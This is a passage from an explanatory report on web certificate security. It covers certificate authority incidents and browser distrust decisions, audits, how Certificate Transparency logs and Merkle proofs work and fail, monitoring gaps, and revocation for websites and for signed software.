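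| CA misunderstood or did not know a rule | 69 | 8 |
| Business decision or testing | 52 | 5 |
| Individual human error | 37 | 9 |
| Faulty internal procedure | 29 | 6 |
| Inadequate check of an applicant | 24 | 4 |
| Poor security | 15 | 2 |

The 52 business decisions are the most troubling, because the CA generally knew the rule and put its own interests first. Some CAs backdated certificates to evade the ban on the outdated hash function, and one charged customers to revoke certificates whose keys a software flaw might have exposed.

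Many of the other mistakes were harmless to users, but in 33 more serious incidents a CA issued, or could have issued, a certificate that would let an impostor pose as somebody else's website. Inadequate checks of applicants caused 15 of these incidents, software bugs nine, and poor security only five. Carelessness was therefore a more common cause than poor security, even for the kind of certificate that DigiNotar's attacker wanted, though a single break-in can produce hundreds of such certificates.

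CAs reported only 67 of the 379 incidents themselves, and 59 of the 77 organisations in the comparison never reported any. But self-reports rose from 8% of incidents in 2017 to 31% in 2018, and in January 2019 they made up 12 of 22.

These trends call for some caution. The number of recorded incidents tripled from 45 in 2016 to 135 in 2017, at least partly because researchers had begun to search the public logs with programs that detect badly formed certificates. The catalogue also omits failures that no one noticed, and it makes a CA that admits its mistakes look worse than one that hides them. DigiCert has by far the most incidents, with 60, but it reported 22 of them itself.

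### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock

The CA Entrust reported six of its eight incidents in that catalogue itself, which ties it for the highest rate of self-reporting. Five years later, on 27 June 2024, Google nevertheless announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. A few hours earlier, *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) had described the CA's persistent problems with Mozilla and other root programs going back to 2020.

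Google said it distrusted Entrust because of a pattern of rule-breaking, broken promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress after incidents, as quoted in Keyfactor's *Google’s Distrust in Entrust*. Entrust had admitted mistakes, but that was not enough without correcting them. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), said the company was disappointed but understood "what led us here".

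Google removed Entrust much more gently than Symantec. Chrome rejected only certificates issued after a cut-off date and accepted earlier ones until they expired. Google first set the cut-off at the end of October 2024, but later moved the start of blocking to 12 November to coincide with a major Chrome release (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024).

This method needs a reliable date, because a CA facing removal could backdate its new certificates. Chrome therefore used the time a public log recorded the certificate instead of the date Entrust wrote on it. Google also let administrators simulate the block beforehand to see which of their sites it would affect.

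Google used the same approach for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary. On 30 May 2025 it announced that Chrome would reject certificates that either company issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) restates its test for keeping a CA, which is that the CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk. Google had lost confidence in both companies after a year of what it called "patterns of concerning behavior". *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, quotes that phrase and describes the announcement as part of a recurring cycle in which some CAs fail to learn from earlier removals.

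Website owners got about four months' notice in Entrust's case and two months' in 2025, and they could delay switching CAs by renewing an old certificate just before the deadline. Google pointed out this option but added that they would have to switch eventually. Continuing to trust old certificates makes sense when a CA has been careless, since most of them are probably correct and will expire soon. Distrusting only new certificates would not have stopped DigiNotar's attacker, whose forgeries already existed.

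None of these removals shows whether browser makers could drop one of today's largest CAs. In March 2019, the public logs that Serrano and colleagues examined contained about 98,000 unexpired certificates from Entrust and 92 million from Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates for free. Let's Encrypt's certificates were two-thirds of the total.

### What auditors examined

All of these CAs were subject to regular audits, which root programs require. An outside auditor examines each CA, usually against the WebTrust criteria or standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The CA's managers state in writing that they have followed the rules, and the auditor gives an opinion on that statement. If the auditor lists exceptions, the opinion is "qualified". People usually call an opinion without exceptions a clean audit.

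DigiNotar had passed its audits, but Symantec's auditors eventually reported problems. Symantec's staff had been issuing improper test certificates since 2009, and by its own account the company discovered this only in September 2015, so several years of audits had apparently missed it. After the affair became public, Symantec widened the scope of its next audit, and the auditors confirmed a long list of violations, including employees who could issue certificates without authorisation and system logs that nobody had reviewed. Mozilla received these qualified reports without objecting, and later conceded that this made it unreasonable to act on them alone.

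In 2016 Symantec split its audit year in two. The reports for the first half again listed many of the same problems, while those for the second half were mostly clean. Mozilla suspected that Symantec had split the year to avoid a qualified audit for all of it. None of the 2016 reports contained an exception about the partners' audits, although the CrossCert affair began only weeks later.

Symantec's main defence over CrossCert was that it had relied on the partners' own audits and that an auditor had let it down. Mozilla found that those audits should have worried anyone who read them:

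- CrossCert's audit left out some of the Symantec roots under which it could issue certificates, because CrossCert had reduced the scope to save money. Symantec noticed this only in 2017.
- Certisur apparently never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.
- Certsuperior used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. A later audit found untrained staff, an insecure network and people with access to issuance who should not have had it.
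- Certisign's audits were in order, though the latest was overdue.

CrossCert's case shows why an audit's scope matters. In an audit report on the former Symantec CAs, DigiCert (2019) lists each CA certificate by serial number and fingerprint, and each set of written practices by version. The auditor's opinion does not cover a CA missing from such a list, even one that browsers trust. Mozilla found eight intermediate CAs missing from one of Symantec's audits.

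Auditors also check only a sample of the certificates a CA has issued. If a fraction p of the certificates is faulty and an auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of finding no faulty ones is roughly (1 − p)ⁿ. CrossCert had 127 confirmed faults among about 10,000 certificates, so a random sample of 100 would have missed them all about 28% of the time. A sample of that size would miss a single forgery among 10,000 certificates 99% of the time. Serrano and colleagues found two incidents in 2018 in which the sample the auditors received did not include the faulty certificates.

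Auditors also have a conflict of interest. Serrano and colleagues point out that a damning report could get a CA removed from browsers, and the auditor would then lose a client. They do not claim that auditors commonly soften their findings for this reason. But of the 379 incidents they studied, 25 concerned audit reports that were wrong, misleading, late or missing, and the CA itself disclosed only one of those 25. They held an auditor primarily responsible for seven of the 379 incidents.

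## What does Certificate Transparency catch, and what does it miss?

Under Certificate Transparency (CT), CAs record their certificates in public logs, so anyone can look through all of them, whereas an auditor sees only a sample. The specification *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) turned the 2011 proposal for such logs into the design that browsers still follow.

A CA can still issue a false certificate, but CT makes it hard to use in secret. Browsers reject certificates that lack proof of submission to a log, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

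### From the CA to the log to the browser

Suppose a thief tricks a CA into issuing a certificate for bank.example. Under CT, the following should happen:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes ordinary software reject it. Signing a precertificate for the wrong party already counts as misissuance.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log checks that it leads back to a CA the log accepts, which keeps out spam and shows who is responsible. The log does not check whether the applicant owns bank.example.
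3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA normally copies the SCTs into the final certificate.
4. When the thief's server presents the certificate, the visitor's browser checks the SCTs against a built-in list of log keys. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require SCTs from two different log operators, plus a third SCT if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days, according to Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*.
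5. A monitor, which is a program that downloads every new log entry, finds the certificate and alerts the bank, provided the bank has signed up for alerts.

In 2011, an intruder who controlled the DigiNotar CA forged a Google certificate, and nobody outside DigiNotar noticed for seven weeks. To use such a certificate against a current browser, an intruder would first have to submit it to the logs, because controlling a CA does not give them any log's key. Google could then find it there within about a day.

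The thief may still have time to do harm, because the certificate works as soon as the CA issues it. The log may take a day to add the certificate, and the bank then has to notice it and get it revoked.

### A tree of eight certificates

If a log were an ordinary list, its operator could quietly delete an embarrassing entry. Logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that boils all the entries down to one 32-byte hash. A log with eight certificates, d0 to d7, looks like this:

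```
                     root
              /                \
         h0123                  h4567
        /     \                /     \
     h01       h23          h45       h67
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
   |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
   d0   d1   d2   d3      d4   d5   d6   d7
```

The bottom row of hashes comes from the certificates, and every hash above it comes from the two hashes below:

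- h0 = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d0)
- h01 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h0 ‖ h1)

The symbol ‖ joins two strings of bytes. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a certificate. The log operator periodically signs the root to produce a signed tree head.

To prove that d5 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. This is an inclusion proof. Anyone who has the certificate d5 can compute h5 from it and then work upwards:

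1. h4 and h5 give h45.
2. h45 and h67 give h4567.
3. h0123 and h4567 give the root.

If the result equals the signed root, d5 is in the tree. To fake the proof, an operator would have to find different data with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to do.

Doubling the size of the tree adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with n entries contains about log₂ n hashes. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Real logs reach this size, such as DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log, which held about 1.25 billion entries in April 2025.

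A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root, the hash of h0123 and h45, when the log had six certificates. The log now has eight, and the operator supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The monitor recomputes the old root from h0123 and h45. It then combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, and h0123 with h4567 to get the new root. If both roots match the signed ones, the first six certificates are unchanged. If the operator had altered d2, h0123 would be different and wouldn't produce the old root. For 2³⁰ entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

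### Two trees, or a broken promise

These proofs apply to one tree at a time, and a dishonest operator could keep two. An operator working with a CA that has forged a certificate for bank.example could show the victims a tree that contains the forgery and show the bank's monitor a tree without it. Entries would only ever be appended to each tree, so both would pass every consistency check. To expose this attack, called a split view, somebody has to compare the signed tree heads that different people received. Two different roots for the same tree size, both signed by the operator, prove that something is wrong with the log.

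An operator could also sign an SCT, which is a promise to log a certificate, and never add the certificate to any tree. A browser could catch this by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but Treitz and Künnemann found that none of the browsers they could check does so. One reason is privacy, since each request would tell the log operator which site the user was visiting.

Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and monitors to "gossip", or exchange tree heads, but left the details to a later document. Gossip is still an academic proposal. Google has instead built a partial check, called SCT auditing, into Chrome. If a user opts in, Chrome sends Google a random sample of the SCTs it receives, and Google checks that the certificates are in the logs.

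Treitz and Künnemann used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to model what happens when CAs, logs and monitors misbehave in any combination. They asked whether the available evidence would always identify the guilty parties and never an innocent one. Basic CT met this standard only if the log was honest. SCT auditing removed the need for an honest log, but gossip did not, because if an operator left a certificate out of every tree, everyone's tree heads would still agree.

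This result is about a model. In practice, Chrome audits only a sample of certificates, from users who opt in, so a forgery used against a handful of people could easily escape the audit. SCTs must also come from two operators, which gives some further protection because an attacker would need the help of both.

### Why logs have failed

The known failures look more like bad engineering than fraud. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, the log never added a certificate it had issued an SCT for. In four others, the log signed inconsistent tree heads, which is what a split view would look like from outside. One of those four operators had reused a log's key for a test log, and another had connected a test log to live data. Ayer attributes two failures to cosmic rays. Only one failure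 is known to have involved an attacker, who compromised a log's private key, but the causes of four others are uncertain.

*DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) gives the company's account of how it lost three logs in the spring of 2025. The logs' databases were too slow for the number of certificates coming in. On 17 March, Google told DigiCert that logs had missed their deadlines for adding certificates. Ten days later, Google said that SCT auditing was regularly reporting violations by two of them, Sphinx and Wyvern. A third log, Nessie, broke down at about 880 million entries, and some certificates were still missing from its tree after several days.

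DigiCert's own systems had been sending alerts about Nessie since 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. The company blamed "alert fatigue", gaps in training and unclear responsibility. The checks on logs worked here, although the fault was an accident that DigiCert had no reason to hide.

It was also much easier to remove a log than to remove a CA. DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log failed that summer, and on 9 July *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new SCTs from it after 24 July. Certificates that already had Yeti SCTs would keep working as long as they had another SCT from a log that Chrome had not retired. Website owners with such certificates did not have to do anything, whereas Symantec's customers had been forced to replace theirs. A certificate can have SCTs from several logs, so it can survive the loss of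 one, but it usually depends on a single CA.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The logs had exposed Symantec's unauthorised test certificates, but detection worked less well in a case from 2025. Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for the network address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare, an American network company, runs a service at that address and had not authorised any of the certificates.

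Millions of devices use Cloudflare's DNS resolver to translate website names into network addresses. Devices that encrypt their lookups contact the resolver by its own network address, so its certificate has to contain that address. An attacker who could intercept traffic between Cloudflare and a device that trusted Fina could have used one of Fina's certificates and its private key to read the user's lookups and return false addresses.

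Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence of such an attack, but adds that Cloudflare probably could not have seen one. Fina said it had mistyped the addresses during internal tests and had destroyed the private keys immediately, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Cloudflare could not verify Fina's account, which was much the same defence Symantec had offered ten years earlier.

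The certificates were not subtle. They listed names such as test1.hr, most of them unregistered, and one gave the owner as a fictional company, TEST D.D. Fina revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them, perhaps as part of its tests, but left another in force for more than three months. The logs had held evidence of the problem for a year and a half before anyone raised the alarm:

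| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate |
| 1 September 2025, 05:23 | Someone posts about the certificates on the forum Hacker News |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report but handles it wrongly |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report and makes the same mistake |
| 3 September, 10:59 | A message on a public CT mailing list reaches the right team |
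| 3 September, 12:16 | Cloudflare notifies Fina, Microsoft and an EU trust service provider |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last one |

Once the right people at Cloudflare knew, it took less than 20 hours to deal with certificates that had been accumulating for 18 months.

Cloudflare missed these certificates even though it runs its own CT logs and a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates. It gave three reasons. The monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had so many names and certificates that staff could not have reviewed every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because there were so many alerts, it had also left them off for some of its domains.

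The logs worked as designed throughout. Laurie and colleagues had warned that logs do not themselves detect misissued certificates and that domain owners have to check them. CT prevents nothing unless somebody acts on what is in the logs, and finding a false certificate takes someone who checks the logs and knows which certificates are legitimate. Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered but was not checking. Outsiders who read the logs can spot an oddity such as TEST D.D., but they usually cannot tell a well-made false certificate for a bank from a real one.

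Cloudflare also called the discovery "a lucky one". Browsers require SCTs, but most DNS software does not, so Fina's certificates would have worked in some DNS software even if Fina had never logged them. A malicious CA in Fina's position could have left its certificates out of the logs. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did.

Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert let customers opt out of logging until the start of that month. The new rule does not apply to a CA outside Chrome's list, as Fina was.

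### How much do monitors miss?

Most website owners do not read the logs themselves, because logs were already receiving about 15 million new records a day in 2022. They rely on outside services, which may be incomplete. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, searched six of these monitors for certificates belonging to about 4,000 websites every day for 52 days in early 2020. They combined the answers into a reference set of 964,050 certificates and checked which ones each monitor had left out:

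| Monitor | Missed at least once | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The first column makes some monitors look worse than they were. Most of SSLMate's gaps came from searches that failed with an error message, so the user would at least have known to try again. Many other gaps were delays. For example, crt.sh found almost all of its late certificates within six days.

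The certificates that a monitor never returned are more worrying. Entrust's search showed at most 5,000 results, and Facebook's search lost certificates when the results ran to several pages. Entrust's search was also case-sensitive, but browsers ignore case in domain names, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate from a search for www.facebook.com by writing the name as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

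These figures are more than six years old, and Sun and colleagues reported the faults they found to the companies. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), also found large gaps. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked on a CT mailing list whether anyone had a remedy. Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, replied that the earlier study was badly flawed. He said the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's results, had counted certificates that browsers would never accept, and could not name one valid certificate that was missing.

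Ayer was defending his own product, but the later study supports him on this point because SSLMate eventually returned every certificate. The choice of monitor evidently matters a great deal, and a website owner can reduce the risk by using two.

### New logs and Merkle Tree Certificates

Logs in the original format have become expensive to run. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs was approaching seven figures. People trying to download a whole log could overload its database, and when operators limited download speeds, monitors fell behind.

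Let's Encrypt has moved to a newer format, the static log, which stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 entries or hashes each, which are cheap to store and copy. A static log also adds a certificate to the tree before returning an SCT, so the SCT is no longer a promise to add the certificate later. Ayer traced at least six of the 23 failures, and probably ten, to logs that accepted certificates before adding them to the tree.

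Static logs have also had faults. The operator IPng retired one in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data in its tree. Some of Cloudflare's new logs lost files that summer. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, admitted that the company's monitor had recorded the problem without sending an alert. This was about a month before Cloudflare learned of the certificates for 1.1.1.1.

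A bigger change, called Merkle Tree Certificates, would merge the certificate with the log. A CA would put new certificates into a public tree and sign the root, which may cover millions of them. The website would then send the browser a proof that its certificate is in the tree, instead of a separate signature for each certificate. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that a CA could not issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. The design is mainly meant to reduce the data sent, because quantum-resistant signatures are large.

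Google and Cloudflare have been testing the design. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* reports that, early on, the trial covered about 1,000 websites and half the users of a test version of Chrome, and its largest proofs were 512 bytes. Google plans to bring in experienced log operators in early 2027 and other CAs later that year.

A split view would still be a risk under the new design, because the CA itself would build the tree. Google wants independent organisations, which it calls mirroring cosigners, to take part as a safeguard. According to slides on transparency.dev, the trial has no outside witnesses or mirrors, so it does not test this.

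Google is also considering requiring CAs to publish lasting proof that an applicant controlled the domain. At present only the domain's owner can say with confidence whether a certificate is legitimate, but published proofs would let anyone check whether the CA had properly checked for that control. Fina could not have produced such a proof for 1.1.1.1. However, an attacker who briefly hijacked a bank's network traffic could still pass the CA's check, and the published proof would look genuine to everyone except the bank.

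## How well has revocation worked for websites and signed software?

Finding a false certificate protects nobody until software stops accepting it. The CA has to revoke the certificate, and the revocation has to reach every browser that might encounter it. For most of the web's history, revocations reached browsers unreliably. Browser makers and CAs have recently improved this, partly because a website can replace its certificate at any time. That isn't possible for a program signed years ago or for a signed photograph, so signed software is the better guide to how well revocation is likely to work for C2PA.

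### Lists, queries and stapled answers

The oldest method is the CRL, the CA's signed list of revoked serial numbers. Each certificate includes the address of its CRL, so a browser can download the list and look for the certificate's number. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome et al., 2015) found that the CRL for a typical certificate was 51 kilobytes, but Apple's largest was 76 megabytes. Most CRLs expire within a day, so browsers would have to keep downloading them.

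With OCSP, the browser instead queries the CA's status responder and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is usually under a kilobyte, but each query shows the CA which website someone at a particular network address is visiting. Investigators could count DigiNotar's victims in Iran only because the company's responder had recorded their queries.

Stapling removes most of this privacy problem. The website fetches the OCSP answer and sends it to visitors along with its certificate. The CA signs the answer, so the site cannot alter it. But website owners had to switch stapling on, and many did not. Liu and colleagues found in March 2015 that only about 3% of certificates were hosted only on servers that supported stapling. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* had put the share at 24% a year earlier. The estimates differ widely, but by either one, most sites did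 not use it.

### What a browser does when no answer comes

If a browser can't check whether a certificate has been revoked, because the CA's server is down or a network blocks the query, it can refuse to open the page (hard fail) or treat the certificate as good (soft fail). Most browsers chose soft fail, since users would otherwise have blamed them for failing to open pages that worked elsewhere.

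Soft fail gives no protection against an attacker who can block the OCSP response, and an attacker with a stolen website certificate usually can. To use a stolen certificate for bank.example, the attacker has to get between the bank and its customers, for example by running the Wi-Fi network in a café. The attacker can then also block the browser's OCSP query, and the browser accepts the certificate when it receives no response. Stapling does not help, because the attacker can leave out the stapled response, and the browser cannot tell whether the site ever used stapling.

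Websites could close this gap with Must-Staple, a marker in the certificate instructing browsers to require a stapled answer. But very few customers requested it, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, and the CA stopped issuing certificates with the marker in May 2025.

Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 certificate set-ups. No mobile browser checked for revocation. On desktop computers, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it could not find out whether the certificate had been revoked. Liu and colleagues favoured rejecting the certificate in that case (hard fail), which they thought would put useful pressure on CAs with unreliable servers. Browser makers had objected that an attacker could then take thousands of websites offline by overloading one CA's responder. Liu and colleagues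 replied that CAs could spread copies of their answers across many servers, as large websites do with their pages.

### What website owners did after Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL. A visitor's computer could test a connection by sending a short piece of text and stating its length, and the server would send the text back. Vulnerable versions did not check the length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 65,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which sometimes included the private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these messages, so owners could not tell whether anyone had stolen their keys. Up to 17% of encrypted web servers were vulnerable, and their owners all needed to install a corrected version, get a certificate for a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

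Heartbleed gave researchers a rare chance to measure revocation, because they knew which certificates owners should revoke and from what date. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used 28 scans of the Internet to collect 628,692 valid certificates from the million most popular domains. Three weeks after the disclosure, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. When owners did replace a certificate, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, so anyone who had stolen the old key could still have impersonated the site.

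The CAs do not seem to have caused the delay, since they had updated more than 95% of their CRLs within the previous day. Revocations also fell sharply at weekends, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act.

By March 2015, CAs had revoked over 8% of all unexpired certificates, compared with about 1% before Heartbleed. Many of these revocations had little effect because Chrome no longer checked ordinary certificates online. It relied instead on a list that Google compiled and sent out with updates, and Liu and colleagues found that this list contained 0.35% of all revocations.

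CAs can also hesitate when a revocation would affect many customers. In 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in one of its checks and announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates. It eventually revoked 1.7 million, according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021).

### Sending every revocation to the browser

Google's approach gives the browser revocation data in advance, so an attacker cannot block the revocation check during an attack, and no CA finds out which sites the user visits. The difficulty is fitting millions of revocations into a small download.

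Mozilla's solution, CRLite, was originally a series of Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a very compact record of a set. It recognises everything in the set but also matches a few things that are not. Suppose there are 1,000 revoked certificates and 100,000 good ones, and each filter wrongly matches 1% of what it should not:

1. Filter 1 stores the 1,000 revoked certificates. It also matches about 1,000 good ones by mistake.
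2. Filter 2 stores those 1,000 good certificates. It also matches about 10 revoked ones.
3. Filter 3 stores those 10 revoked certificates. It also matches about 10 of the good ones in filter 2.
4. Filter 4 stores those 10 good certificates and, most likely, matches none of the revoked ones in filter 3.

The browser checks the certificate against the filters in order and stops at the first one that does not match. The certificate is good if the browser stops at filter 1 or 3, or if all four filters match. If the browser stops at filter 2 or 4, the CA has revoked the certificate. The result is correct for every certificate that Mozilla included when it built the filters.

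Mozilla can correct the filters' mistakes in advance only because Certificate Transparency gives it a list of the certificates in use. The filters give meaningless results for a certificate not on that list. Firefox therefore checks the log timestamp to make sure the certificate is old enough for the filters to cover, as the blog Insufficient Coffee (2020) explains. Firefox also checks that the CA publishes usable CRLs.

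Firefox began regularly using CRLite to check for revoked certificates with version 142 in August 2025, according to Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)*. Mozilla says the production version uses a newer compression method and needs about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. At its release, Mozilla's *CRLite* described Firefox as the only browser with fast, comprehensive revocation checks that keep users' browsing private. Mozilla put Chrome's coverage at about 1% of revocations, according to a summary on daily.dev. Firefox 142 also stopped using OCSP for ordinary certificates.

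The certificate authority Let's Encrypt also dropped OCSP. It shut down its responders on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in CRLs. Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. A year earlier, he had warned in *Intent to End OCSP Service* (2024) that the change might affect some software other than browsers.

### Certificates that last 47 days

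The web's other remedy is to depend less on revocation. If a certificate expires soon, a thief cannot use it for long even if nobody revokes it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten website certificates in stages, with 25 of the 30 participating CAs in favour, according to Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates:

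| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

As of late 2026, certificates can last at most 200 days. DigiCert limits its own to 199 days and will reduce that to 99 on 1 March 2027. De Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* reported that Let's Encrypt planned to offer 45-day certificates from May 2026. By 2029, CAs will also have to recheck that a customer controls a domain if the last check is more than 10 days old. That limit is much longer now, and it was 398 days when Clint Wilson (2025) put the proposal to the vote in *Voting Period Begins*.

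Short certificate lifetimes help most when a theft goes unnoticed for months. They would have done little for DigiNotar's victims. If the forged certificate issued on 10 July 2011 had lasted 47 days, it would have expired on 26 August, three weeks after the interception began and three days before browser makers announced the forgery.

### Signed programs outlive their certificates

Software publishers sign programs much as an AI image service signs a manifest. Windows, which uses a signing system called Authenticode, shows the publisher's name when a program with a valid signature asks for extra privileges. Some antivirus products also examine signed programs less closely, so a signature is valuable to malware writers.

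A website presents its certificate at every visit, so its owner can replace an old certificate without visitors noticing. A released program, however, may stay on millions of computers with its original signature. If that signature expired with the certificate, the publisher would have to sign the program again and redistribute it to every user. Publishers therefore ask a time-stamping authority (TSA) to time-stamp the signature. Windows then accepts the signature indefinitely if the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. C2PA uses time-stamps for the same purpose.

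Malware authors can also get time-stamps, because a time-stamping authority receives only a hash of what it stamps and cannot inspect the program. Once the certificate expires, someone who stole the signing key can no longer make new signatures that Windows will accept, but time-stamped signatures made earlier keep working unless the CA revokes the certificate. A code-signing CA therefore has to keep publishing the revocation for as long as anyone might run the program, whereas a website's CA can stop once the certificate expires.

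### Which signatures should a revocation cancel?

When a CA revokes a code-signing certificate, it sets an effective revocation date. Windows rejects programs signed after that date and continues to accept those with a time-stamp from before it. Suppose a publisher has a certificate that is valid for the whole of one year, and a thief copies the key in the spring. Three possible dates give these results:

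| Revocation date | Honest program, February | Malware, June | Honest program, August | Malware, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of issue, 1 January | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 June | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 September | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

No date gives the right result for all four programs, because the publisher and the thief were using the key during the same months. The CA can choose even the June date only if it knows about the earliest malware. If someone later finds a sample from May, the CA has to change to an earlier date.

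Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, used device drivers with valid signatures. The attackers had made the signatures with keys stolen from two neighbouring chip companies in Taiwan. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) reconstructed the history of one of the certificates, which VeriSign had issued to Realtek. Realtek had used it to sign legitimate programs both before and after the malware was signed. VeriSign set the revocation date to the day the malware was signed, which stopped the driver but also invalidated every legitimate program signed since then.

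Hard revocation sets a certificate's revocation date to the day it was issued, which invalidates the signatures on all malware signed with it. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for this reason. The choice is easy when an impostor deceived the CA into issuing the certificate, since it was probably never used to sign legitimate programs. When the key was stolen, hard revocation also invalidates the honest publisher's own programs, which harms the publisher and its users.

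Removing a trust anchor can do the same damage on a larger scale. Airlock Digital's *Microsoft's Revocation of Verisign's G5 Root Certificate* describes how legitimate signed programs had problems when Microsoft withdrew an old VeriSign root. Nobody could replace the certificate on files already in circulation.

### How much signed malware stays valid?

Researchers cannot scan the Internet for code-signing certificates as they can for website certificates, so they start from signed files. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras used reports from Symantec's antivirus customers and from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus products. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 products flagged it. Among 153,853 signed files, they found 189 pieces of properly signed malware, which used 111 certificates in total.

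Thieves had apparently stolen the keys to 72 of these certificates. Impostors or shell companies had obtained another 27 by deceiving a CA. The researchers wrote to 23 of the publishers whose keys seemed to have been stolen. Eight replied, and five of those had not known about the abuse. One said all its developers had access to the computers that held its keys.

In one study, CAs had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates used to sign malware. An estimated 80% of abused certificates were still unrevoked 5.6 years after they first signed malware. CAs were also less likely to revoke a stolen certificate (15%) than one obtained by identity theft (41%), perhaps because revoking a stolen certificate would hurt the legitimate company that owned it.

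In a larger study, *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and downloaded 215 CRLs every day for about five months. The daily downloads showed when CAs published revocations, because a CRL gives a revocation's effective date but not its publication date. CAs took an average of 171 days to revoke a certificate after antivirus products first detected malware signed with it. The median was 38 days, as a few very slow cases raised the average. The rules allowed only seven days from the time someone alerted the CA.

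Part of the problem is that nobody sees all the malware. The researchers estimated the number of abused certificates with a method biologists use to count fish. If one sample contains n₁ certificates, a second contains n₂, and p certificates appear in both, the total is about n₁n₂/p. Using Symantec's data and VirusTotal's as the two samples, they estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates had signed malware at any one time. The two sources together contained just over a third of them. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which makes p too large.

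CAs had set an effective date after the issue date in 83% of revocations. In at least 45 cases the date was too late to catch known malware, once by 1,019 days. Other failures happened after the CA had made its decision:

- 788 certificates contained no address for checking revocation.
- 13 CRLs were unreachable throughout the study. One reseller had closed its certificate business and let the CRL's domain name lapse.
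- CAs had removed 278 revoked certificates from their CRLs. One explained that its system deleted them on expiry, which would have been normal for website certificates.

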